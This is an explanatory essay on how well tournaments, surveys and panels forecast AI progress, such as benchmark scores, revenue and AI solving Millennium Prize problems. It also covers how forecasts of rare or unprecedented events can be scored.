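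The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made initial forecasts, tried to persuade people who disagreed, and then gave final forecasts. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Some of the 172 questions were about the next few years, and others were about dangers to humanity over the rest of the century.

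By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
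| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both did badly. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.95 was fairly close to the experts' 0.84, but their log scores were much further apart, at −3.8 for the superforecasters and −2.5 for the experts.

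The experts did better on all four questions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all four outcomes depended on progress in language models.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected slower progress than experts in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. With so few technologies in the sample, their overall accuracy could easily have been higher or lower.

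The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. By comparison, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Yet individual participants failed to beat two baselines, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast may have slightly outperformed "no change", but it didn't beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules do well on such questions. The result therefore doesn't show that a trend line would have done well on the AI questions alone, and "no change" would have failed badly on them.

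### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey asked a more specialised crowd to forecast about a year ahead. Of its 421 respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

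| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
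| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which changed two of the starting values. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The combined forecast is less impressive than it looks, because it was more accurate than either group's only because their errors partly offset each other.

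The RE-Bench result is also uncertain because it comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks other models available at the time might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

Respondents forecast low Cybench scores for two main reasons. Some thought the tasks were hard and didn't extend the trend in earlier scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous. Respondents expected rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified because companies were working hard to improve their scores, and because benchmark scores often rise quickly once models start to do well. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and doesn't know why scores stopped short of 90%.

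The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions about one company's decisions are weak evidence of forecasting accuracy.

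Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The outcome fell within 87% of these ranges on SWE-bench Verified, 70% on Cybench and only 58% on revenue. Many respondents therefore forecast revenue too low and with too much confidence.

The 2026 edition closed on 25 January. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, among other subjects. Most of its questions concern the whole year, so a fair comparison won't be possible until the year ends.

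### LEAP's forecasts for 2026 and beyond

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For numerical questions, people usually give a median and their 25th and 75th percentiles.

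Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the panel, compared some of these forecasts with results up to October. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public were furthest from the truth and that experts did better but were still too low. The table combines LEAP's median forecasts with the latest results:

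| Question | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | experts 31%, public 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | experts 55%, public 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | experts 14% | at least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
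| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The first FrontierMath forecast was too low but reasonable. The median expert thought there was a 25% chance of a score above 41.3% at the end of 2025, and the result fell just below that. The forecasts for later years were far worse. For the end of 2030, the median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 93%, and AI systems passed that score more than four years early.

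LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the panel forecast future scores on it. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. That equalled the experts' median forecast for 2030. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025.

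A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous best models had solved one each. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, and a score of 33% on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 points. The experts' forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, but it was equivalent to only about two problems, so a model could far exceed it by solving just a few more.

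METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their abilities by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. When LEAP asked about this measure on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Less than three weeks later, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that this was already close to what experts and superforecasters expected for the end of December. Todd's forecast was 6 hours, which he considered on track in October.

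The superforecasters' revenue forecast of $90 billion for the end of the year was also too low. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in the summer and reports that Anthropic's had reached $65 billion by the end of July, for a combined total of more than $105 billion.

Checking forecasts before their deadline biases the results towards finding that they were too low. If someone predicts a record score of 75% for 2030, a higher score in 2026 proves the forecast too low, but nobody can prove it too high until 2030. For example, LEAP's experts also expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, and that forecast could still turn out to be much too high. The final results may therefore look more balanced than Todd's comparison. Even so, the FrontierMath forecasts were too low by a wide margin.

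Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on employment or economic output by now. He thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high. But he found that almost nobody had foreseen how soon AI would solve famous open problems in mathematics.

### Who was in the crowd

The AI Digest respondents and LEAP's panel both forecast the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025. The AI Digest median of 40% was almost exactly right, while LEAP's experts said 31% several months later, with more information. The AI Digest crowd expected very advanced AI unusually soon, which could explain their success.

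However, the two groups saw different baseline scores. After the o3 announcement, AI Digest respondents saw a score of about 24% from OpenAI's own tests. LEAP's panel saw Epoch AI's score of 19% for a later model, o4-mini. Epoch AI's tests were also used to settle both questions, and o3 scored only about 18.7% on them.

From those starting points, the AI Digest median implied a gain of 16 points in about a year, and the LEAP experts' median implied a gain of 12 points in about eight and a half months, which is nearly the same pace. If the AI Digest respondents had started from Epoch AI's lower figure for o3 and expected the same gain, they would have forecast about 35%. Their forecast was nearly perfect partly because their starting value was too high.

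Forecasters who expected very fast progress did better on some questions than on others. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 in the AI Digest survey. They did particularly well on Cybench, where progress exceeded the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose less than the median respondent expected. They did less well on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench because they overestimated progress. All three had agreed to have their names published, so the results may leave out colleagues who did worse.

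*AI 2027* has a mixed record. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as quickly as in the scenario, which means it overestimated the pace of progress. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

Superforecasters have sometimes expected slower AI progress than experts and sometimes faster. In the XPT's first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their missing Minerva, a model that had just raised the record from 7% to 50%. Experts may have done better because they had already heard about it. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected faster progress than its experts on METR's time-horizon measure. Their median date for reaching a time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with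 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

The public expected the slowest progress on most of these questions. The average forecast from a large public contest could therefore be less accurate than that of a panel of specialists. But LEAP's experts have done best relative to the public on AI questions where progress was fast. If progress slowed sharply, the public's lower forecasts would look better.

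### Which trend people extended

The AI Digest respondents' biggest error was on revenue. Many of those who explained their reasoning expected it to double or triple within the year. They also started from a figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. The outdated figure explains part of the error, but more of it came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose nearly fivefold in a year.

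LEAP's panel had a similar problem when it forecast the share of work done with AI assistance. The organisers had told the panel that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, but the researchers behind that figure later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. According to Todd, most panelists expected about 4% by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. If the true starting point was near 4%, these panelists were predicting almost no growth when they thought they were predicting a doubling.

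Forecasters in 2026 had reasons to expect slower revenue growth. Simple exponential curves had fitted OpenAI's and Anthropic's past revenue almost perfectly, but Epoch AI pointed out that such fast growth often slows as companies get larger. Investor reports suggested that Anthropic expected to grow at most fourfold in 2026. Its annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had already grown about sevenfold by July. At least one of the companies was therefore too cautious as well, even though they presumably know their customers better than any forecaster does.

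Todd explains many of his own low forecasts in a similar way. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would continue or return to the earlier one, so he often chose a number halfway between. That is sensible when it's unclear which trend will hold, and it would have scored reasonably well either way. But if most forecasters reason like this and the faster trend continues, they will underestimate progress on many questions at once.

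New benchmarks are harder to forecast because they have hardly any history. When forecasters first predicted MATH scores, only a few systems had attempted the test. One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks had changed soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A LEAP panelist used the same approach for FrontierMath. The panelist noted that MATH scores had climbed from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and considered a FrontierMath score of 70 to 80% or more plausible by 2028, which was one of the higher forecasts but still too low.

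Others on the panel expected progress to slow. Some thought the fastest gains were over, and one mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics. Murphy and colleagues published these explanations with the numerical forecasts, so readers can check both.

Expecting every sudden improvement to continue would also have led to errors. In Epoch AI's survey analysis, the writer recalls expecting in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, but the result was 40.7%. He believes he gave too much weight to o3's jump from 2% to about 25%, though in hindsight he thinks even a 75% forecast wasn't unreasonable.

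### Points or log-odds?

Todd also says his forecasts were wrong to treat progress in terms of percentage points, so that after a rise from 2 to 4%, he expected a score of 10% to become 12% next. He now thinks that going from 2 to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10 to 20%.

This rule can't hold near the top of the scale, because a score of 60% can't double. Log-odds solve this problem:

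log-odds of a score = ln(score / (1 − score))

Doubling a low score adds roughly 0.7 to the log-odds, and so does halving the error rate at high scores. A rise from 10% to 20% is therefore equal on this scale to a rise from 80% to 90%.

Some forecasts look better or worse when their errors are measured this way:

| Forecast | Median | Outcome | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
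| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 | +0.55 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 | −0.57 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 62% | 82% | −20.0 | −1.03 |
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 | −1.94 |

The SWE-bench Verified forecast was much closer than the OSWorld forecast in percentage points, but their errors were almost equal in log-odds. Forecasters expected the best model to fail on 12% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, and it failed on 19%. The MATH forecast was very inaccurate on either scale.

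Thinking in log-odds can also change a forecast, but so can the choice of starting date. The best FrontierMath score was about 1% in June 2024, 19% in April 2025 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Someone who wanted to predict the score for September 2026 could have extended a straight line from either of the earlier dates, on either scale:

| Trend extended to September 2026 | Straight line in points | Straight line in log-odds |
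|---|---|---|
| From June 2024 to December 2025 | 61% | 85% |
| From April to December 2025 | 64% | 68% |
| Actual score | 94% | 94% |

All four forecasts are too low. Switching to log-odds adds 24 points to the forecast if the trend starts in June 2024, but only about 4 points if it starts in April 2025. The closest line depends heavily on the first score, about 1%, which represents only a handful of correct answers, so a few more or fewer would have changed the line considerably.

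Extending the trend in log-odds would have corrected the panel's forecasts for 2026 but produced a large error for 2025. In April 2025, someone who extended the trend since June 2024 would have predicted a score of about 77% for the end of 2025, almost twice the actual score. The LEAP experts' median forecast of 31% was much closer.

Organisers who use "the trend continues" as a baseline therefore need to specify the trend's starting date, its scale and the source of the scores. Publishing two or three trend lines would be even better, because a single badly chosen line is easy to beat.

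## How can forecasts of rare or unprecedented events be judged?

Trend lines only help with things that people have already measured several times. Some of the most important questions about AI concern events that are unlikely in any one year or have never happened. Ordinary scores are of little use for judging such forecasts unless people make hundreds of them, yet a small difference between two low probabilities can matter a great deal to someone who has to act.

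### Events with a track record and events without one

Some rare events have a well-known frequency. If about 1,000 of every million houses burn down each year, an insurer can forecast a 0.1% chance for a typical house. The insurer can check the forecast within a year by counting the fires among a million houses. There should be about 1,000, give or take about 60 if the fires are independent.

The houses form a comparison class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that the event's frequency among them is a reasonable starting point. People might disagree about whether wooden houses need their own class, but most sensible classes give roughly similar answers. An event that has never happened has a past frequency of zero, so forecasters must use the frequency of something else, and their choice can change the answer enormously.

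One traditional remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

chance next time = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

Suppose someone in 2025 wanted to estimate the chance that AI would solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics within a year. Laplace's rule of succession would give 1/27, or 3.7%, if they counted 25 years without a success, but 1/5, or 20%, if they thought AI had been capable of a serious attempt for only three years. The rule also treats the chance of success as the same every year, which is a poor assumption when the systems keep improving.

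### Why 1% and 0.1% score almost alike

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%, which is ten times too low. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081. A forecaster who says 50.9% when the true chance is 50% receives the same expected penalty.

The log score separates them better. The first forecaster's expected advantage is

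0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.023 − 0.009 = 0.014

Scores here are in nats, the units of a natural logarithm. The better forecaster's advantage is small compared with the effect of luck. On any one question, the better forecaster outscores the other by 2.30 if the event happens and trails by 0.009 if it doesn't, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.23.

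Over N independent questions, the better forecaster's expected lead is 0.014 × N, and its standard error is 0.23 × √N. The expected lead reaches 1.645 standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance, at about 720 questions, or about 1,320 with the Brier score. Even with that many questions, the actual lead would fall short of the threshold roughly half the time.

About seven events should happen in 720 such questions, and those seven provide most of the evidence. Linked questions provide much less evidence than independent ones. If the correlation between questions is r, any number of them provides at most as much evidence as 1/r independent questions. A contest could therefore match 720 independent questions only if r were below about 0.0014, and no contest about AI is likely to have a correlation nearly that low.

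### One event can decide the ranking

Suppose three people enter a contest of 50 independent questions, each about an event with a 1% chance. One always says 0.1%, the lowest probability Metaculus accepts, which amounts to answering "no" every time. The others always say 1% and 5%. The table gives their total log scores:

| Forecast on every question | No events (60.5% of contests) | One event (30.6%) | Two events (7.6%) |
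|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.05 | −6.96 | −13.86 |
| 1% | −0.50 | −5.10 | −9.69 |
| 5% | −2.56 | −5.51 | −8.45 |

The forecaster who always says "no" wins about 60% of the time, when none of the events happens, even though the forecaster who says 1% is exactly right. If one event happens, the forecaster who says "no" drops from first to last, and that event accounts for 99% of their total penalty. If two happen, the forecaster who overestimated every probability fivefold comes first.

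A correct "no" reveals little. Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* asked whether this would happen before July 2025, and the consensus of 75 forecasters was 0.8%. It didn't happen, so the consensus received a log score of −0.008. Someone who thought the idea absurd and said 0.1% would have received −0.001. AI solved one of the problems 14 months after the deadline, but no one could have predicted this from the scores on the earlier question.

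The log score penalty can be very large when an event judged unlikely happens. The XPT superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for an olympiad gold medal incurred about the same penalty as 375 forecasts of 1% for events that don't happen, combined. A ranking of people who forecast rare events therefore depends mostly on whether one of those events has happened yet.

### When 0.5% and 2% call for opposite choices

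Suppose a precaution costs 1 and fully prevents a loss of 100. Without it, the expected loss is 100 times the probability of the event, so the precaution is worth taking if that probability is above 1%:

| Forecast | Expected loss without the precaution | Cost of the precaution | Better choice | Brier score if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 | Do nothing | 0.000025 |
| 2% | 2 | 1 | Take the precaution | 0.0004 |

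If the true annual chance of an event is 2%, relying on a forecast of 0.5% doubles the expected cost but worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.000225. In any one year, the chance is 98% that the event will not happen and that whoever advised against a precaution will seem to have been right.

The Brier score misses this because it gives equal weight to every possible decision threshold. Suppose the loss is 1, a precaution costs t, and the decision maker takes it whenever t is below the forecast q. The average cost over all values of t from 0 to 1 is

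average cost = q²/2 + y(1 − q)

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Doubling this and subtracting y gives (q − y)², the Brier score. Only 1.5% of the thresholds lie between 0.5% and 2%, so a forecast that leads to the wrong choice there hardly affects the score. The log score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100%.

An organiser who knows what decision a forecast will inform can score forecasters by the loss from the choice their forecast implies. For example, anyone who says more than 1% loses 1 point, while anyone who says less loses 100 points if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Forecasters still can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs, but forecasts of 2% and 90% earn the same score. A single occurrence of the event can also still decide the ranking.

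The threshold falls as the loss grows. If the loss were 10,000, the precaution would be worthwhile above a probability of 0.01%. The lowest forecast Metaculus accepts is ten times that, so any forecast entered there would justify the precaution.

### Forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. Grigori Perelman proved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2003, but the other six were still unsolved in 2025. By then several groups had forecast when AI would solve one of them.

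AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in 27 years, according to VentureBeat. Todd reports that the median date in the December 2024 survey was about 2054, or about 30 years away. The forecast had therefore moved slightly later during a year of rapid progress.

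AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, but only about 10% of the people invited responded. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers thought staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey samples from.

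The researchers' median date of 2054 isn't enough on its own to calculate a log score, because it doesn't show what probability they gave to a solution by September 2026. Someone who thought the chance was the same every year and would add up to 50% over 30 years would have given about 4%. Another person with the same median might have given far less.

LEAP's experts answered a more precise question in August and September 2025, about whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, and found that all three groups gave broadly similar forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* adds the superforecasters' median for 2030 and the forecasts of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on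 LEAP:

| Forecaster | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Median LEAP superforecaster | – | 20.5% | – |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |
| Todd | 7% | – | – |

The experts' forecasts varied widely around the medians. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, a tenth gave at least 95%, and another tenth gave 10% or less.

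### Which past cases should count?

Many panelists with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one solution in the next five years is about 18%. Mayland preferred to count from when mathematicians first posed the problems, which he put at roughly 100 years ago on average. At a rate of one solution per 700 problem-years, the chance that anyone will solve one of the remaining six within five years is only about 4%.

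Panelists with high forecasts mostly ignored these rates or argued that AI had made them irrelevant. They cited gold medals at the mathematical olympiad and rising FrontierMath scores. They also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Press coverage later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid motion.

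Sceptics answered that a gifted student can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. They noted that AI systems solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems.

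Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that human history is the right guide, which implies a 4% chance of a solution. They give the other 20% to the view that AI has changed everything, which implies an 80% chance. Their forecast is

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 80% = 19%

This estimate is close to the panel's median for 2030. Swapping the weights raises the estimate to 65%, while using 18% instead of 4% for human history raises it only to 30%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how much the forecaster trusts each comparison, and historical frequencies can't determine that.

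Mayland said he didn't know whether benchmarks were a useful comparison. He gave the most weight to Hassabis' statement, so he had to judge whether it was a serious prediction or an exaggeration. He also imagined how his forecast might fail, and concluded that he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it.

Metaculus' forecasters were more optimistic than the LEAP experts about the near future on some questions. They gave a 58% chance on *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* and a 40% chance on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* Multiplying these gives a 23% chance of a solution by AI before 2028, more than twice the LEAP experts' median for 2027. This is only a rough comparison, because the questions had different rules and the 40% applied no matter when the next problem was solved.

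A smaller group on Metaculus became less optimistic as the solution approached. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast moved from December 2033 to December 2035, and the estimated chance of meeting these conditions before 2030 fell from 39.3% to 26.5%. Only 14 people had answered by January 2025 and 17 by June 2026, so a few new forecasts could account for the change.

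### The proofs of autumn 2026

AI had advanced rapidly in mathematics by the time of that second snapshot. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician bet that progress would not stall soon and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

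Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at a conference in July. A fair number seemed to expect AI to keep complementing human researchers, but Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected it to surpass them very soon.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the company used about 10,000 AI agents and that computers checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the proof shows a smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years.

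Even OpenAI's researchers, who had given the model all six open problems a week earlier, were surprised. "We didn't expect it to solve any," one of them, Noam Brown, said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

A second solution followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), two independent groups confirmed the 17-million-line Lean proof the next day.

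### What did the forecasters get wrong?

Under the panel's rules, the correct answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no", even though Todd calls his 7% forecast "woefully off". Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The institute requires a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. For the Poincaré conjecture, the process took more than seven years.

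Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* notes that the same conditions apply to the new proof, so neither result can be recognized before late 2028. Recognition could come later or not at all, because the institute hasn't decided whether to award the Riemann prize, and its president told BBC News that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" (IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

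The forecasts for 2027 look excellent or terrible depending on which event we score:

| Forecast for 2027 | Brier score for recognition by the institute, if "no" | Brier score for a correct proof |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| Todd, 7% | 0.0049 | 0.86 |
| Median LEAP expert, 10% | 0.0100 | 0.81 |

Mayland does best on the first measure and worst on the second. He chose 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, and his 40% for 2030 shows that he took the possibility of a proof seriously. Someone who thought AI was incapable of such work might also have said 2% and received the same score. We could distinguish the two forecasters only by their reasons or their forecasts for later years.

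Even if we count the proofs themselves, one miss doesn't show that a forecaster was badly calibrated. Someone who gives 10% to each of ten independent events should expect one of them to happen. An expert who said 50% also gave the outcome only five times the probability of one who said 10%. That is slightly stronger evidence of foresight than calling two coin tosses correctly, which someone who always knows the result does four times as often as a guesser.

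The mathematical results are much stronger evidence that forecasters underestimated AI. Hindustan Times reports that AI had helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, so the Navier–Stokes proof was not just a lucky exception. But these successes have a common cause, and they are much weaker evidence about who will be right on other subjects.

The proofs also let us check the forecasters' reasoning. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and he hadn't expected AI to master FrontierMath so soon. Some LEAP panelists had argued that AI would need an entirely new architecture, but Claude, which helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a language model. The argument that AI would struggle to invent new concepts is harder to assess. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that OpenAI's October proof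 of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas people had already toyed with.

Hassabis' prediction was close on both the problem and the date, although a rival company reached the result first. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with a July 2025 forecast of the progress in mathematics, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy" at the time. Both successes deserve some credit, but AI executives make many bold predictions, and people are more likely to remember the ones that come true.

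### The same belief in a different format

Low probabilities are also hard to judge because people's answers can depend on the format of the question. Alongside the XPT, the organisers surveyed the public about the risk of human extinction, asking some people for percentages and others for odds, such as 1 in 1,000. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that the estimates given as odds were about six orders of magnitude lower, which is the difference between 1% and 1 in 100 million.

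One commenter thought that people who see a percentage scale tend to choose a number between 1 and 99. Another suspected that the question about odds drew lower answers because it apparently came with examples of very unlikely events. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show the same examples with both formats.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament itself, because most of the experts had already formed views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first commenter replied that even a much smaller effect would matter. If switching to odds lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 instead of a million, a 1% estimate would become 1 in 100,000.

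Averaging forecasts can't remove an error caused by the question format if every forecaster sees the same format. Scoring can't correct the error either, since nobody can score forecasts of human extinction.

The way a question groups dates can also affect forecasts. Mantic, a forecasting website, had two play-money markets on when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem. In the first, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, traders gave 35% to a single option covering 2030 to 2049. The second, which had almost the same name, divided nearly the same period into four options, which together received 70%. Traders put the chance of a solution between 2025 and 2029 at 55% in the first market and only 31% in the second. Different traders or trading dates may explain part of the difference, but people also tend to give a period more probability when it is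 split into several options.

Wording produced an even larger gap in the AI Impacts surveys. In 2024, researchers gave a median date of 2042 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported a similar gap a year earlier, with dates of 2047 and 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be fairly close. According to Portfolio, the organisers don't fully understand why they aren't, though the definitions and the framing may each explain part of the gap.

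Readers can also misunderstand what a percentage refers to. According to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected a LEAP result after critics noticed that it had presented predictions of other people's judgements as probabilities of the outcome. Someone who expects 20% of a panel to describe AI progress as rapid may still be almost certain that progress won't be rapid.

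### Better ways to ask about small probabilities

The institute's employee described low-probability forecasting as "very little studied" and said a project to improve it was under way. Until researchers have tested better methods, organisers can at least check whether people's answers are consistent.

Contest organisers could first test forecasters on rare events whose frequencies are known, such as deaths from lightning. Forecasters who can't tell a chance of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 100 million on those questions probably can't do so for an AI disaster, so organisers could give their forecasts less weight. However, doing well on the lightning question wouldn't show that a forecaster had chosen a good comparison class for AI.

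Another method is to ask forecasters for the order of magnitude first. They decide whether the chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then narrow it down. This makes very low answers easier to give, but the lowest range offered may influence their answers. Researchers could measure this effect by showing different ranges to different groups.

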